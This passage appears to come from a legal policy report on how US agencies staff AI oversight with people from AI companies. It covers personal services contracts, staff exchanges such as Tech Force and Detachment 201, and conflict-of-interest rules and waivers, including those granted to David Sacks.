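Section 37.104 of the FAR combines the two opinions. It keeps Pellerzi's six features almost word for word, but only as a guide. The key question, taken from Mondello, is whether the government will exercise "relatively continuous supervision and control" over the contractor's workers.

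### Applying the signs to a lab engineer

Suppose a lab has an ordinary service contract with an agency that tests AI models. The lab's engineer has a desk at the agency, uses the agency's computers and takes instructions from a civil servant every morning.

| Sign in FAR 37.104(d) | The engineer's position |
|---|---|
| The work takes place on site | She works in the agency's office |
| The government supplies the main tools and equipment | She uses the agency's computers and testing software |
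| The services contribute directly to the agency's assigned function | Testing models is her unit's job |
| Civil servants do comparable work in the same or a similar agency | Present if the agency or a similar one employs its own testers |
| The need will probably last more than a year | Probably present, since labs keep releasing models |
| The work reasonably requires government direction to protect the government's interests, keep control of the function or keep a federal official fully responsible for it | Probably present, because an official relies on the tests to approve or block a product |

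She clearly shows at least three of the signs, and probably all six. The daily orders are the biggest problem because they amount to continuous supervision. Sporadic, unauthorised supervision of one worker among many matters less under the section, but these instructions come every morning.

Lawful wording alone would not solve this, because under the FAR a contract's status depends on both its terms and how the agency manages the work. If the contract put the lab in charge of its engineer but civil servants began directing her anyway, the arrangement could become a personal services contract.

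To comply, the agency could order a test report on each model and keep the right to reject the report. A manager from the lab would assign and supervise the engineer's daily work. Moving her back to the lab's office would help, but location matters less than who directs her.

The rules make mistakes in classifying contracts fairly hard to trace. *Service Contracts-General*, the FAR subpart that contains section 37.104, requires the contracting officer to decide whether a proposed contract is personal and to consult a lawyer in doubtful cases. But it does not require a memorandum of the facts and reasoning for nonpersonal contracts, so an officer who wrongly classifies the engineer's contract as nonpersonal may leave no explanation on file. The subpart does require contract staff to identify themselves as contractors in meetings and on the telephone where their status is not obvious, unless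 the agency decides that no harm can come from failing to do so.

Breaking the ban would not make the engineer a federal employee. In *Costner v. United States* (1981), a man claimed retirement credit for years of work under a federal contract. The Court of Claims held that federal work and federal supervision could not make up for the lack of an appointment. The engineer would therefore work like a civil servant without being subject to most of the ethics rules for civil servants. Gleason's case presents the opposite problem, because Gleason has an appointment but the real supervisor may be elsewhere.

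### Statutory exceptions

The FAR cites section 3109 as an example of a law that permits personal services contracts. Section 1091 of Title 10 also allows the Defense Department to use them for health care staff in military medical facilities, and section 2396 of Title 22 allows them for foreign aid work abroad. When an agency relies on one of these authorities, the contracting officer must obtain a lawyer's opinion. If the contract is with an individual expert, the officer must also coordinate with the personnel office.

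Temporary staff from employment agencies have a separate exemption. In 1989 the Office of Personnel Management decided that the Pellerzi and Mondello opinions should no longer prevent federal agencies from using them. Under the FAR, their work is now not considered personal services. However, federal agencies may use them only briefly or intermittently and may not use them to displace federal employees.

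Congress has also relaxed the time limits on section 3109 appointments for parts of HHS. The National Institutes of Health may appoint up to 220 experts and consultants without those limits, and the HHS instruction lists another 151 places at the National Cancer Institute, 50 at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality and 20 at the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. Technical agencies evidently want some specialists for longer than a year. A future AI regulator could ask Congress for the same flexibility.

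A section 3109 contract with an organisation may leave a gap in the limits on who can make final agency decisions. If the agency used one to obtain the engineer from her lab, agency staff could give her daily orders. Part 304 would not stop her from making final decisions because she would have no appointment, and FAR 7.502 would exempt the contract from subpart 7.5. *Service Contracts-General* also forbids contracts for inherently governmental functions and does not repeat the exemption, but it refers to subpart 7.5, so a court might apply the exemption there too. The engineer would still need a valid delegation of authority, which would be difficult to justify for someone the agency does not employ.

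### The case for relaxing the ban

In 2007 the Acquisition Advisory Panel, which Congress had created to review federal purchasing law, recommended removing the prohibition. Services had grown to more than 60 per cent of federal procurement spending, and contract staff often worked beside civil servants on the same tasks. The panel found that agencies had created cumbersome procedures to avoid appearing to supervise these workers, which made some contracts inefficient.

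The panel also argued that the legal basis for the ban was mistaken. Under the Pellerzi and Mondello opinions, supervision could create an employment relationship, but *Costner* and similar cases show that nobody becomes a federal employee without an appointment. The panel would have let civil servants direct contract workers on the substance of their work, within the scope of the contract, but kept limits on the government's role in hiring, leave, promotion and performance ratings. It also wanted the Office of Federal Procurement Policy to issue guidance on where agencies could use such contracts, and GAO to study the results within five years.

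The argument from *Costner* is sound, but it addresses only one reason for the ban. An agency that can supervise contract workers as it does its own staff has less need to recruit through open competition, whether or not those workers gain federal status. It can also expand its workforce beyond the number of employees Congress expected.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious objection. The panel itself found that most federal ethics rules did not apply to contract workers, even those who did the same jobs in the same offices as civil servants. It opposed applying the full rules to them because that would be costly and hard to enforce, and suggested contract clauses and training instead. Those measures might be adequate for someone who maintains a payroll system, but they look weak for the engineer, whose employer could gain or lose a great deal from the tests she runs.

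But to comply with the present ban, the agency must leave her daily supervision to the lab, even though direct orders from a civil servant would give the government more control over how she tests her employer's model. A defender of the ban would reply that work needing such close direction should be done by a federal employee, and that section 3109 already lets the agency appoint her. Appointing her is the better option for tests that decide whether a product can be sold, since it would at least bring her under the criminal law on financial conflicts. The panel's proposal is easier to defend for routine technical support.

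## Loans of staff between companies and agencies

An agency can sometimes borrow a lab engineer instead of hiring her away from the lab. She works at the agency while the lab keeps her job open and perhaps goes on paying her. The legal routes differ in whether companies can take part and in what borrowed staff may decide. The Defense Department has a permanent exchange with companies, but Congress has banned company staff on that exchange from inherently governmental work. Tech Force, a hiring programme that began in December 2025, gives company staff on leave ordinary federal jobs, and that ban does not cover them.

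| Route | Who can take part | Who pays | Maximum length | Government decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy Act detail | Employees of another federal agency | Usually the borrowing agency, by reimbursement | None in the Act | Possible with a valid delegation |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of other governments, universities, some non-profits and federally funded research centres | Either side or both | Two years, plus two | Possible with a valid delegation |
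| Defense Department exchange | Company employees | The company | Two years, renewable to four | No inherently governmental work |
| Temporary organisation | Appointees, volunteers and federal staff on detail | The organisation, a home agency or nobody | Three years for the organisation | Depends on the law or order behind it |
| Detachment 201 | Technology executives | The Army for reserve duty, companies for their main jobs | Part-time reserve service | The Army describes the role as advisory |
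| Tech Force | Early-career recruits and company managers on leave | The agency, while company shares may keep vesting | Two years | No special ban |

### Details between agencies

The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency order goods or services from another, and agencies use it to lend each other staff. The home agency keeps paying the worker, and the borrowing agency reimburses it. In a 1985 decision, the Comptroller General held that lending staff without reimbursement generally misuses the home agency's budget, because the money is spent on another agency's work. He allowed exceptions for loans that also further the home agency's own work and for brief loans with minimal cost.

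A company can't lend anyone under the Act, since the worker must already belong to a federal agency. But someone who joins one agency can then move to others. If a federal technology office appointed the engineer as a special government employee (SGE), it could lend her to the agency that approves AI models, which wouldn't have to appoint her itself.

A federal employee on loan to a second agency would still be a federal employee and would keep her ethics obligations. Section 207 of Title 18, which restricts what former officials can do after they leave, treats a person on detail as an employee of both agencies. The loan alone would not authorize her to make decisions at the second agency. She would need a new delegation of authority there.

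### Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from outside the federal government. The current regulation, eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, covers state, local and tribal governments, universities and "other eligible organizations". The Department of the Interior's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Mobility Program* also lists federally funded research and development centres and requires each assignment to benefit both sides.

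The Act excludes ordinary for-profit companies. Its definition of other organisations covers associations of state and local governments or their officials, certain non-profits, and federally funded research centres. The non-profits must offer professional advisory, research, educational or development services to governments or universities as one of their principal functions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an organisation seeking certification had to supply a statement from the tax service of its non-profit status.

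An AI lab organised as a company therefore cannot lend an engineer under this Act. A non-profit affiliate of the lab could do so only if providing qualifying services were a principal function of the affiliate. Companies can still be involved indirectly, because the test applies to the lending organisation. A research institute that depends on donations from AI companies could apparently qualify, and a university could lend a professor who also consults for a lab. Companies also run some of the federally funded centres under contract, as a Honeywell subsidiary does at Sandia National Laboratories.

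An assignment can last two years and be extended for up to two more, according to PolicyRisk's *OPM Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments*. The two organisations agree how to divide the cost. The agency can give the person a temporary appointment or take them on detail. The Act treats people on detail as agency employees under the main conflict-of-interest statutes, although their home organisations may keep paying them.

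The Intergovernmental Personnel Act does not ban staff on loan from doing inherently governmental work. The National Science Foundation has long used university scientists on such assignments to run research programmes and recommend which proposals to fund. Their universities compete for the same money, so excluding companies from these assignments does not remove conflicts of interest.

### The Defense Department's exchange with companies

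Congress created a separate exchange for the Defense Department in the defence authorisation act for 2017. Under section 1599g of Title 10, the department can send employees to a company or take in a company's employees, if the company and the employee agree. The Department of Defense's *PPTE Information Paper* (2025) explains that each placement needs a written agreement and lasts three months to two years, renewable up to four years in total. The company pays the people it sends and can't charge the cost to a federal contract. Either side can end a placement at any time and for any reason, so a lab could recall its engineer halfway through a project if it disliked how the work was going.

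Under the statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Public-private Talent Exchange*, a company employee on assignment "may not perform work that is considered inherently governmental in nature". The ban has no exception. Before 2021, company employees could do such work "only when requested in writing by the Secretary of Defense", but Congress removed that option in the defence authorisation act that became law on 1 January 2021. The engineer could therefore test an AI system for the Pentagon and recommend what to do about it, but she could not approve or reject it, even if the Secretary asked her to in writing.

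A second restriction, which could matter just as much to an AI lab, bars company employees from access to trade secrets or to other nonpublic information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. Test results for a rival's unreleased model would be valuable to the engineer's lab, so she could hardly evaluate that model. The criminal law on financial conflicts would probably keep her away from her own lab's models too. She could still build general testing tools, help secure networks or train the department's staff.

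The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) describes comparable limits at the Department of Homeland Security, where participants from companies could not manage or supervise, act in the chain of command, or do the work of regular employees. Experts whom an agency appoints under section 3109 face similar restrictions.

Under section 1599g, company employees on loan count as Defense Department employees for the bribery law and for sections 203, 205, 208 and 209 of Title 18, among others. Including section 209, which restricts outside pay, seems odd because the exchange requires the company to keep paying its employee. That specific requirement presumably prevails, but section 209 might still prohibit extra payments, such as a bonus for taking the assignment.

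Congress removed section 207 from that list in 2025. The *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, gives the example of a contractor's engineer who returns to her company after a year. The old rules would have barred her from communicating with her former office for one to two years, but she can now discuss projects with her former colleagues immediately. The department argues that the restriction had caused many top experts to decline assignments.

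The change goes further than that example. Section 207 also permanently bans former officials from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally worked on. Company employees leaving the exchange are now exempt from that ban too. They must still obey the laws against disclosing trade secrets and confidential procurement information, but those laws don't stop them from using their new contacts.

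### Temporary organisations

Section 3161 of Title 5 lets Congress or the President create a temporary organisation, lasting up to three years, for a specific study or project. Its head can appoint staff without the usual competitive hiring, borrow employees from other agencies and accept volunteers. President Trump used this section to create the temporary part of DOGE.

The provision on volunteers treats them as federal employees under the conflict-of-interest statutes, but section 209 exempts people who serve the government without pay, whether or not they are SGEs. A lab could therefore apparently pay its engineer's full salary while she volunteered at a temporary organisation, even for longer than 130 days. She would still have to stay out of matters in which she had a financial interest.

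Section 3161 covers only staffing, so it gives a temporary organisation no power over the public or other agencies. If the President created one to advise on AI, its members could write recommendations immediately, but they could license a model only if an agency with licensing power lawfully gave them that task.

### Detachment 201

The Army uses a military route to bring in technology executives. On 13 June 2025 it swore in four of them as part-time officers in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as senior advisors who will work on targeted projects. They were:

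- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir;
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta;
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI;
- Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer.

The U.S. Army Reserve's *Army Reserve Soldiers front and center of Army's new Detachment 201* (2025) lists artificial intelligence among the specialties of both Sankar and Weil. All four became lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually take well over a decade to reach.

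The Army added three more executives on 10 June 2026: Dane Knecht, Serkan Piantino and Sam Pullara. Army Times' *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit* (2026) identifies Knecht as chief technology officer of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. By then the Army had cut about a year from its process for directly commissioning civilians, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* reports that the Navy plans to follow with its own scheme.

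The definition of an SGE includes reserve officers on active duty solely for training, but those who volunteer for more than 130 days of extended active duty count as regular officers. A part-time member of Detachment 201 would therefore normally be under the lighter ethics rules while on training duty and could keep a company salary, though section 208, the law on financial conflicts, would still apply.

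Recusal has been the main point of dispute. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reports that the Army commissioned the first four executives without a clear commitment that they would recuse themselves from future defence business. Army officials insisted that the executives would take no part in decisions on government contracts, but the article found almost no systematic oversight of the potential conflict. One defence analyst it quotes saw benefits beyond software, such as learning logistics from delivery companies, but nearly all its sources criticised how the Army had introduced the unit.

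Keeping the executives away from contract awards solves only part of the problem. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* quotes a description of the job as evaluating a technical architecture in the morning and advising a general in the afternoon. Advice on architecture can determine what the Army later asks companies to supply. If an executive persuaded a general to build a system around a certain kind of AI software, the companies that sold it would benefit, even if the executive never saw a bid.

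The financial stakes may be large. Ithildin's *Detachment 201*, an unofficial online dossier, puts Sankar's Palantir shares at more than $200 million and records a July 2025 request that the Defense Department's inspector general investigate the unit. Neither the holdings nor the request shows that any member has steered business to a company. But an assurance about contracts offers little protection if nobody checks what the executives advise on.

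### Tech Force

Tech Force is a much larger programme, and its members take federal jobs. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched it to place about 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years, along with some engineering managers on leave from companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025). By comparison, the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The government also needed to replace staff, because the Trump administration had pushed out more than 20,000 technologists in 2025.

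About 20 companies joined Tech Force at the start. Intelligence Community News' *OPM launches US Tech Force* lists Amazon Web Services, AMD, Anduril, Apple, Google Public Sector and Meta among them. MeriTalk's *OPM expands Tech Force with 9 new industry partners* reports that nine more joined in June 2026, including the AI companies Scale AI and Cognition AI, bringing the total to 37. OPM says the partners provide training, nominate employees for temporary government service and help create paths to private-sector jobs for people who finish.

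Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and Anduril were among the companies that planned to send managers. OPM was recruiting more than 100 managers in all. These managers are the programme's embedded industry staff, while most of the early-career recruits presumably keep no company job.

Hiring has been slower than OPM hoped. Agencies had hired roughly 200 people by May 2026, but only 10 had started work. By 17 November about 500 had started, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding, and an official at the General Services Administration said the hiring preference for veterans had made recruitment difficult. OPM still expected to reach 1,000. It is unclear how many of the 500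 are managers on leave from companies.

The programme is also spreading into particular departments. NASA Force began in March 2026, and *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes a similar effort at the Pentagon. OPM is also considering exchanges that would place federal workers in companies, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.

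### Tech Force members' company shares

Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares delivered in instalments. Suppose the lab awarded the engineer 1,200 units in December 2024 that would become shares in 12 equal quarterly instalments. If she resigned at the end of 2025, she would typically lose the last 800. If she took a year's leave to join Tech Force and kept her units, she would receive 400 shares during 2026 while drawing a federal salary.

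Section 209 might have made that a crime for both her and the lab. Its exemptions for SGEs and unpaid service would not cover her, because she would work full-time for a year and the agency would pay her. OPM therefore asked the Justice Department whether Tech Force members could keep such units. In *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), issued on 3 March, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they generally could.

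The answer turned on whether there was an intentional, direct link between the shares and the government work. The office considered six factors:

- how much business the company does with the agency;
- whether the employee can influence the agency for the company;
- whether the company has said it is paying for government service;
- whether it had some other motive for the payment;
- whether people outside government receive the same benefit;
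- whether the benefit depends on government service.

According to the facts OPM supplied, the company had awarded the units for earlier work before anyone discussed Tech Force. The units vested on a fixed schedule as long as the employee remained with the company, including during other kinds of leave. The office reasoned that the company was rewarding past work and trying to retain its employee, not paying for government service. It compared the arrangement to letting an employee's seniority build up during a leave of absence.

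Under the opinion, however, new units awarded during government service could create an illegal link in some circumstances. A discretionary award close to the employee's nomination would also raise doubts, so the office advised companies to make any such awards before nominating people. People on leave for government work must not receive better benefits than people on comparable leave for other reasons. Health insurance could cause a problem if the company offered it only to those on leave for government work.

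The hypothetical company in the opinion was also large, publicly traded and diversified. The office did not consider the special features of share awards at start-ups or the more complex pay of top executives. OpenAI was still privately held in March 2026, so its staff do not fully match the example. The managers do not fully match it either. OPM had told the office that the typical recruit would be young and relatively inexperienced, but an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the decision would probably apply mainly to the managers.

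Kupor (2026), OPM's director, defended the result in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*. He argued that nearly everyone the government wanted from the private sector had such deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. He called the opinion binding on the executive branch and expected OPM to use it for further exchange programmes. A court could still read the statute differently, but prosecutors would be unlikely to charge someone who had followed the Justice Department's own advice.

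### Recusal and authority in Tech Force

OPM asked the Office of Legal Counsel to assume that members would recuse themselves from "any matter affecting their origin company". The office relied on that assumption when it concluded that members would have little ability to influence an agency on their employers' behalf. It did not examine whether recusal would work in practice. It suggested that a company with unusually strong ties to an agency might choose not to send people there, but did not think the law required this.

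Recusal would be difficult for someone from an AI lab, since one of Tech Force's aims is to bring more AI into government. If the engineer's agency were choosing an AI system, her lab might be a bidder, or it might lose future business to whichever company won. Reading "any matter affecting" the lab strictly would keep her out of much of the work she was best qualified to do, while a looser reading would let her influence a market in which she held shares.

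Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that in his day advising on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go". Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its former technologists with people who might still be beholden to an outside employer. CREW's later complaint, *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, asks OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's promotion of Tech Force while he held shares in Robinhood, one of the programme's partners. He reported selling at least $1.7 million of the shares in June 2026. The complaint also says the safeguards for members who return to companies are unclear.

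OPM told the Justice Department that Tech Force members would work on separate technology projects at grade GS-14, the second-highest on the main federal pay scale, and would not make policy. That makes the arrangement easier to defend, but it only describes the jobs and does not have the force of the ban in section 1599g. Subpart 7.5 exempts appointees, so it would not stop an agency from later letting a Tech Force manager approve systems or direct civil servants.

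Congress therefore prohibits the engineer from making an inherently governmental decision if she joins the Pentagon through its exchange, but not if she joins through Tech Force. The federal salary at Tech Force would make her less dependent on the lab from month to month, but she would still have her unvested shares and a job to return to.

### Unpaid executives in wartime agencies

The government borrowed company executives on a larger scale in the Second World War. Many business leaders kept their company salaries while working for a dollar a year, or for nothing, at the agencies that ran war production. They helped decide which factories received scarce materials and what those factories made.

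In January 1942, a Senate committee under Harry Truman criticised the government's use of "dollar-a-year men", executives who worked for it while still on company payrolls. The committee worried that these men naturally saw problems as their own industries did, and that their companies could learn of government plans early. It also thought that large companies, which supplied most of the executives, had an advantage over small ones. It did not accuse most of the men of dishonesty, but it wanted the government to stop relying on them.

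Donald Nelson, a former Sears executive who had just become head of the War Production Board, told the committee that he could not do without them. He needed people who understood particular industries, and many had financial commitments they could not meet on a government salary. Kupor makes much the same argument about deferred pay. The committee gave way because it did not want to obstruct the man responsible for war production.

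Congress again allowed executives to serve in government without pay during the Korean War, through the Defense Production Act of 1950. In 1955 and 1956, a House antitrust subcommittee under Emanuel Celler investigated the Commerce Department's Business and Defense Services Administration, where such executives headed many of the industry divisions. It concluded that the department's officials had in many cases automatically approved decisions that business had already made outside government. The subcommittee was not a neutral observer, since Celler was a Democrat and long-standing critic of corporate power investigating a Republican administration. But the decisions it described were governmental in form only, even though the executives involved had been lawfully appointed.

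Congress tightened the Act in 1955, requiring agencies to use full-time salaried staff as far as possible. Unpaid executives were to stay in advisory posts unless the government could not hire someone with the necessary experience on a salary. Agencies also had to publish the names of these executives and their private employers. Tech Force has no such publication rule, and any financial disclosures its members file at grade GS-14 are normally confidential. The public would usually have no official way to find out that the engineer still held shares in her lab.

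## Conflicts of interest, waivers and company shares

The engineer could take a federal job while holding her unvested shares, but they would restrict what she could work on. Section 208 of Title 18 makes it a crime for federal employees, including SGEs, to work on a government matter that affects their own financial interests. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful breach. Employees with a conflict usually recuse themselves, which means staying out of the matter. They can also sell the investment or ask for a waiver, which is written permission to work on the matter despite the interest.

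### What section 208 prohibits

The employee must take part in the matter "personally and substantially". *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (govinfo) lists decisions, approvals, recommendations, advice and investigations as ways of doing so. An adviser can therefore break the law without any power to decide. Under the regulations of the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), a single act at a critical step can be substantial. Directly supervising a subordinate's work counts as personal participation, but merely heading the office that handles a matter does not.

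The work must also concern a "particular matter". Contracts, licences and enforcement cases qualify because they have specific parties. A regulation for one industry also qualifies because it focuses on a discrete and identifiable class of companies. Ethics lawyers call such a regulation a particular matter of general applicability. A policy that affects a large and diverse group of people, such as a change to income tax rates, is too broad to qualify.

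The matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest. OGE describes this in *18 U.S.C. § 208* as a "close causal link". The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant, but an effect that depends on a string of speculative events does not count.

Finally, the employee must know about the interest, which may belong to any of the following:

- the employee, or his or her spouse or minor child;
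- a general partner;
- an organisation that the employee serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee;
- a person or organisation with which the employee is negotiating, or has an arrangement, about future work.

The last two entries matter most for embedded industry staff. While the engineer remains an employee of her lab, the lab's gains and losses count as her own, even if she owns no shares. If the lab suspends her employment during her leave, her right to return would probably count as an arrangement about future work.

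OGE exempts small shareholdings. According to the Justice Department's summary, the limit is $15,000 for a matter with specific parties. For a matter of general applicability, it is $25,000, with a ceiling of $50,000 for all affected investments together. The exemption covers only publicly traded shares, so no stake in a privately held lab qualifies, however small.

### Adolphe Wenzell and the 1962 law

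In 1961, the year before Congress passed section 208, the Supreme Court applied an earlier conflict-of-interest law to an unpaid adviser in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* The case arose from the Eisenhower administration's plan for a private power station at West Memphis, Arkansas, so that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, would not have to expand.

In early 1954 the Bureau of the Budget, the predecessor of OMB, brought in Adolphe Wenzell to advise on the cost of financing the project. Wenzell was a vice-president and director of the investment bank First Boston, which kept paying his salary while the government paid only his expenses. Over the next few months he met the station's sponsors and took part in the early negotiations. First Boston was a likely choice to arrange the financing, and it later did so, although it eventually took no fee.

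The government signed a contract in November 1954 but cancelled the project in 1955, after the city of Memphis decided to build its own power station. The company sued for its costs and won nearly $1.9 million in the Court of Claims. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three and held that Wenzell's conflict of interest made the contract unenforceable.

The Court rejected the company's argument that Wenzell was only an adviser who could not commit the government to anything, because preliminary advice could shape the final contract. It also made no difference that Wenzell's superiors knew about his job at First Boston, because the law at the time, section 434 of Title 18, had no exception for conflicts that a superior had approved. The government did not have to prove that Wenzell was corrupt or that his advice had cost it money, because the Court understood the law as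 a way to keep officials out of situations that might tempt them.

Congress replaced section 434 with section 208 in October 1962, 21 months after the decision. A committee of New York City lawyers had already proposed a full reform in 1960, so the ruling was not the only reason. But two changes closely match issues in the dispute. Section 208 expressly covers advice and recommendations, and it lets the official who appointed someone approve that person's conflict in advance.

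Under current law, Wenzell would probably have been an SGE, and First Boston could lawfully have paid his salary. But he would have needed a waiver to take part in the negotiations once the bank stood to gain from them.

### The two kinds of waiver

Section 208(b)(1) allows a waiver for any employee. The employee must describe the matter and fully disclose the financial interest to the official responsible for the appointment. That official must then decide in writing, before the work begins, that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the employee's services. OGE's regulations list factors for this decision, including the interest's value in dollars and as a share of the employee's wealth, the sensitivity of the matter and the importance of the employee's role in it.

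The other waiver, under section 208(b)(3), is only for SGEs on advisory committees. The appointing official reviews the member's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. A member with a very large shareholding can receive this waiver if the government's need is great enough.

A separate regulation already lets committee members advise on matters of general applicability that affect their outside employers, as long as the effect on the employer is not special or distinct. This exemption covers the financial interest that comes from the job, but not shares in the company. If Jensen Huang is a special government employee on PCAST, the President's technology council, he could rely on the exemption for his post at Nvidia, but he would need a waiver for his Nvidia stock before advising on a rule for chip makers.

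For most staff, the agency head decides whether to grant a waiver. An executive order gives that decision to the White House Counsel, the President's chief in-house lawyer, for White House staff and people the President appoints to committees. The public can request a copy of either kind of waiver, although the agency may withhold information exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

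### The impartiality rule and financial disclosure

OGE's standards of conduct also contain an impartiality rule, which carries no criminal penalty. It covers relationships that could bias an employee even with no money at stake. The rule applies only to matters with specific parties, and an employee may have to stay out of such a matter if a close relative, a business contact or a recent employer is a party to it. The test is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the employee's impartiality, but the agency can authorise the work if the government's need for it outweighs that concern.

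Whether outsiders can check SGEs for conflicts depends partly on pay. According to the Justice Department's summary, SGEs must file a public financial disclosure report if they earn more than a GS-15, the top grade on the main federal pay scale, and expect to serve more than 60 days. Those paid less file confidentially if their decisions could have an economic effect on an outside organisation. This is a poor way to identify the people with the largest conflicts, because it lets an unpaid billionaire file confidentially while requiring a well-paid specialist with modest savings to file publicly.

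### An engineer with $3 million in shares

Suppose the engineer takes a full-time federal post while on leave from her lab. She has $3 million in unvested shares in the lab and $1 million in other assets. Her supervisor asks for her advice on the government's general AI policy, a safety rule for the five largest labs, and an application to release her own lab's new model.

| Assignment | Type of matter | Section 208 | Impartiality rule |
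|---|---|---|---|
| General AI policy | Usually too broad to be a particular matter | Usually does not apply | Does not apply |
| Safety rule for five labs | Particular matter of general applicability | She must recuse herself or get a waiver | Normally does not apply |
| Approval of her own lab's model | Particular matter with specific parties | She must recuse herself or get a waiver | Applies as well |

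She may advise on general AI policy if it concerns a wide range of people. A plan to teach schoolchildren about AI or to encourage its use in many industries would qualify. But a proposal to protect AI developers from lawsuits focuses on an identifiable class of companies, so section 208 would apply even if officials presented it as part of a national strategy.

The rule for five labs is clearly a particular matter. If it delayed new models and cut the value of her shares by 2 per cent, she would lose $60,000. She has a conflict whether she argues for a strict rule or a lenient one, and she would have one even if the expected loss were only $600. The conflict exists even though her shares are unvested, because she will receive them if she stays with the lab.

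She could ask for a waiver, but her shares make up 75 per cent of her wealth, so an official could hardly conclude that they were too small to influence her. Giving up the shares would cost her $3 million and would not remove the conflict, because the lab would remain her employer. She would also have to resign and give up her right to return. Even then, she would probably have to wait before working on a matter in which the lab was a party, since the impartiality rule covers employers from the past year.

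The third assignment is the easiest to judge. If approval raised the lab's value by 10 per cent, she would gain $300,000. Section 208 would bar her from recommending approval or refusal, and from testing the model as part of the review if her results mattered to the decision. She might also have to stay out of decisions on a rival's model, because in a market of five companies, approving one company's model could directly take customers from another.

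### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks worked on AI policy in the White House as an unpaid SGE from January 2025 to March 2026 while remaining a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. When President Trump announced the appointment, Fortune (2024) reported that the job would not require Sacks to sell his assets or disclose them publicly. Sacks had asked for a role that would let him keep working at Craft. He planned to spend half his time on policy in Washington and half in Silicon Valley.

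The White House issued a waiver for Sacks's cryptocurrency investments on 5 March 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes its main provision, which waived any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Sacks could therefore help write rules for the whole industry, but the waiver's terms did not cover contracts, licences or other matters with specific parties.

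Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the White House's reasoning for granting Sacks a waiver in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. His remaining private investments in the industry were less than 3.8 per cent of his total investment assets, and the White House concluded that they were not substantial enough to affect his work. It had consulted OGE but noted that the decision was within its own discretion. Warren asked whether the White House had consulted OGE before or after Trump fired OGE's director, and whether OGE had supported the waiver.

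The percentage is a misleading guide to the amount at stake. Fortune (2025) put Sacks's net worth at about $2 billion. If his investment assets were worth roughly that much, 3.8 per cent of them would be $76 million. The engineer's $3 million would be a far larger percentage of her assets because she has so little else. Comparing an investment with its owner's wealth makes some sense, since a small fraction is less likely to tempt anyone. But OGE's factors also include the dollar value, and tens of millions of dollars is a lot for an adviser to have at stake in the rules he is helping to write.

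A second waiver covered AI. The White House posted the memo on 13 June 2025. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in leading AI companies and large data centre operators, including xAI and Meta. The White House said he had sold or begun to sell over 99 per cent of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest.

The critics' main evidence comes from The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), which found that Sacks, directly or through Craft, had kept 449 investments in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed 11 of these as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although those 438 promoted AI products on their websites and 41 of the 449 had AI in their names. The White House argued in the waiver that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their core business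 "in any material way", but acknowledged that many probably would. The filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates of the sales.

Both counts depend on how "AI company" is defined. By 2025 many software firms advertised an AI feature, so the newspaper's figure probably includes businesses that federal AI policy hardly affects. But the White House's category looks too narrow, because investors pay for what they expect a company to become, and a start-up that will soon depend on AI can gain from favourable policy long before it changes its product.

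Under the crypto waiver, Sacks promoted the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law of July 2025, and worked to get it through Congress. Craft owned 7.8 per cent of BitGo, which serves stablecoin issuers. The stake was worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said the law had no specific benefit for BitGo. That may be true, but a law can enrich a company without singling it out, and the waiver existed to permit work on such measures.

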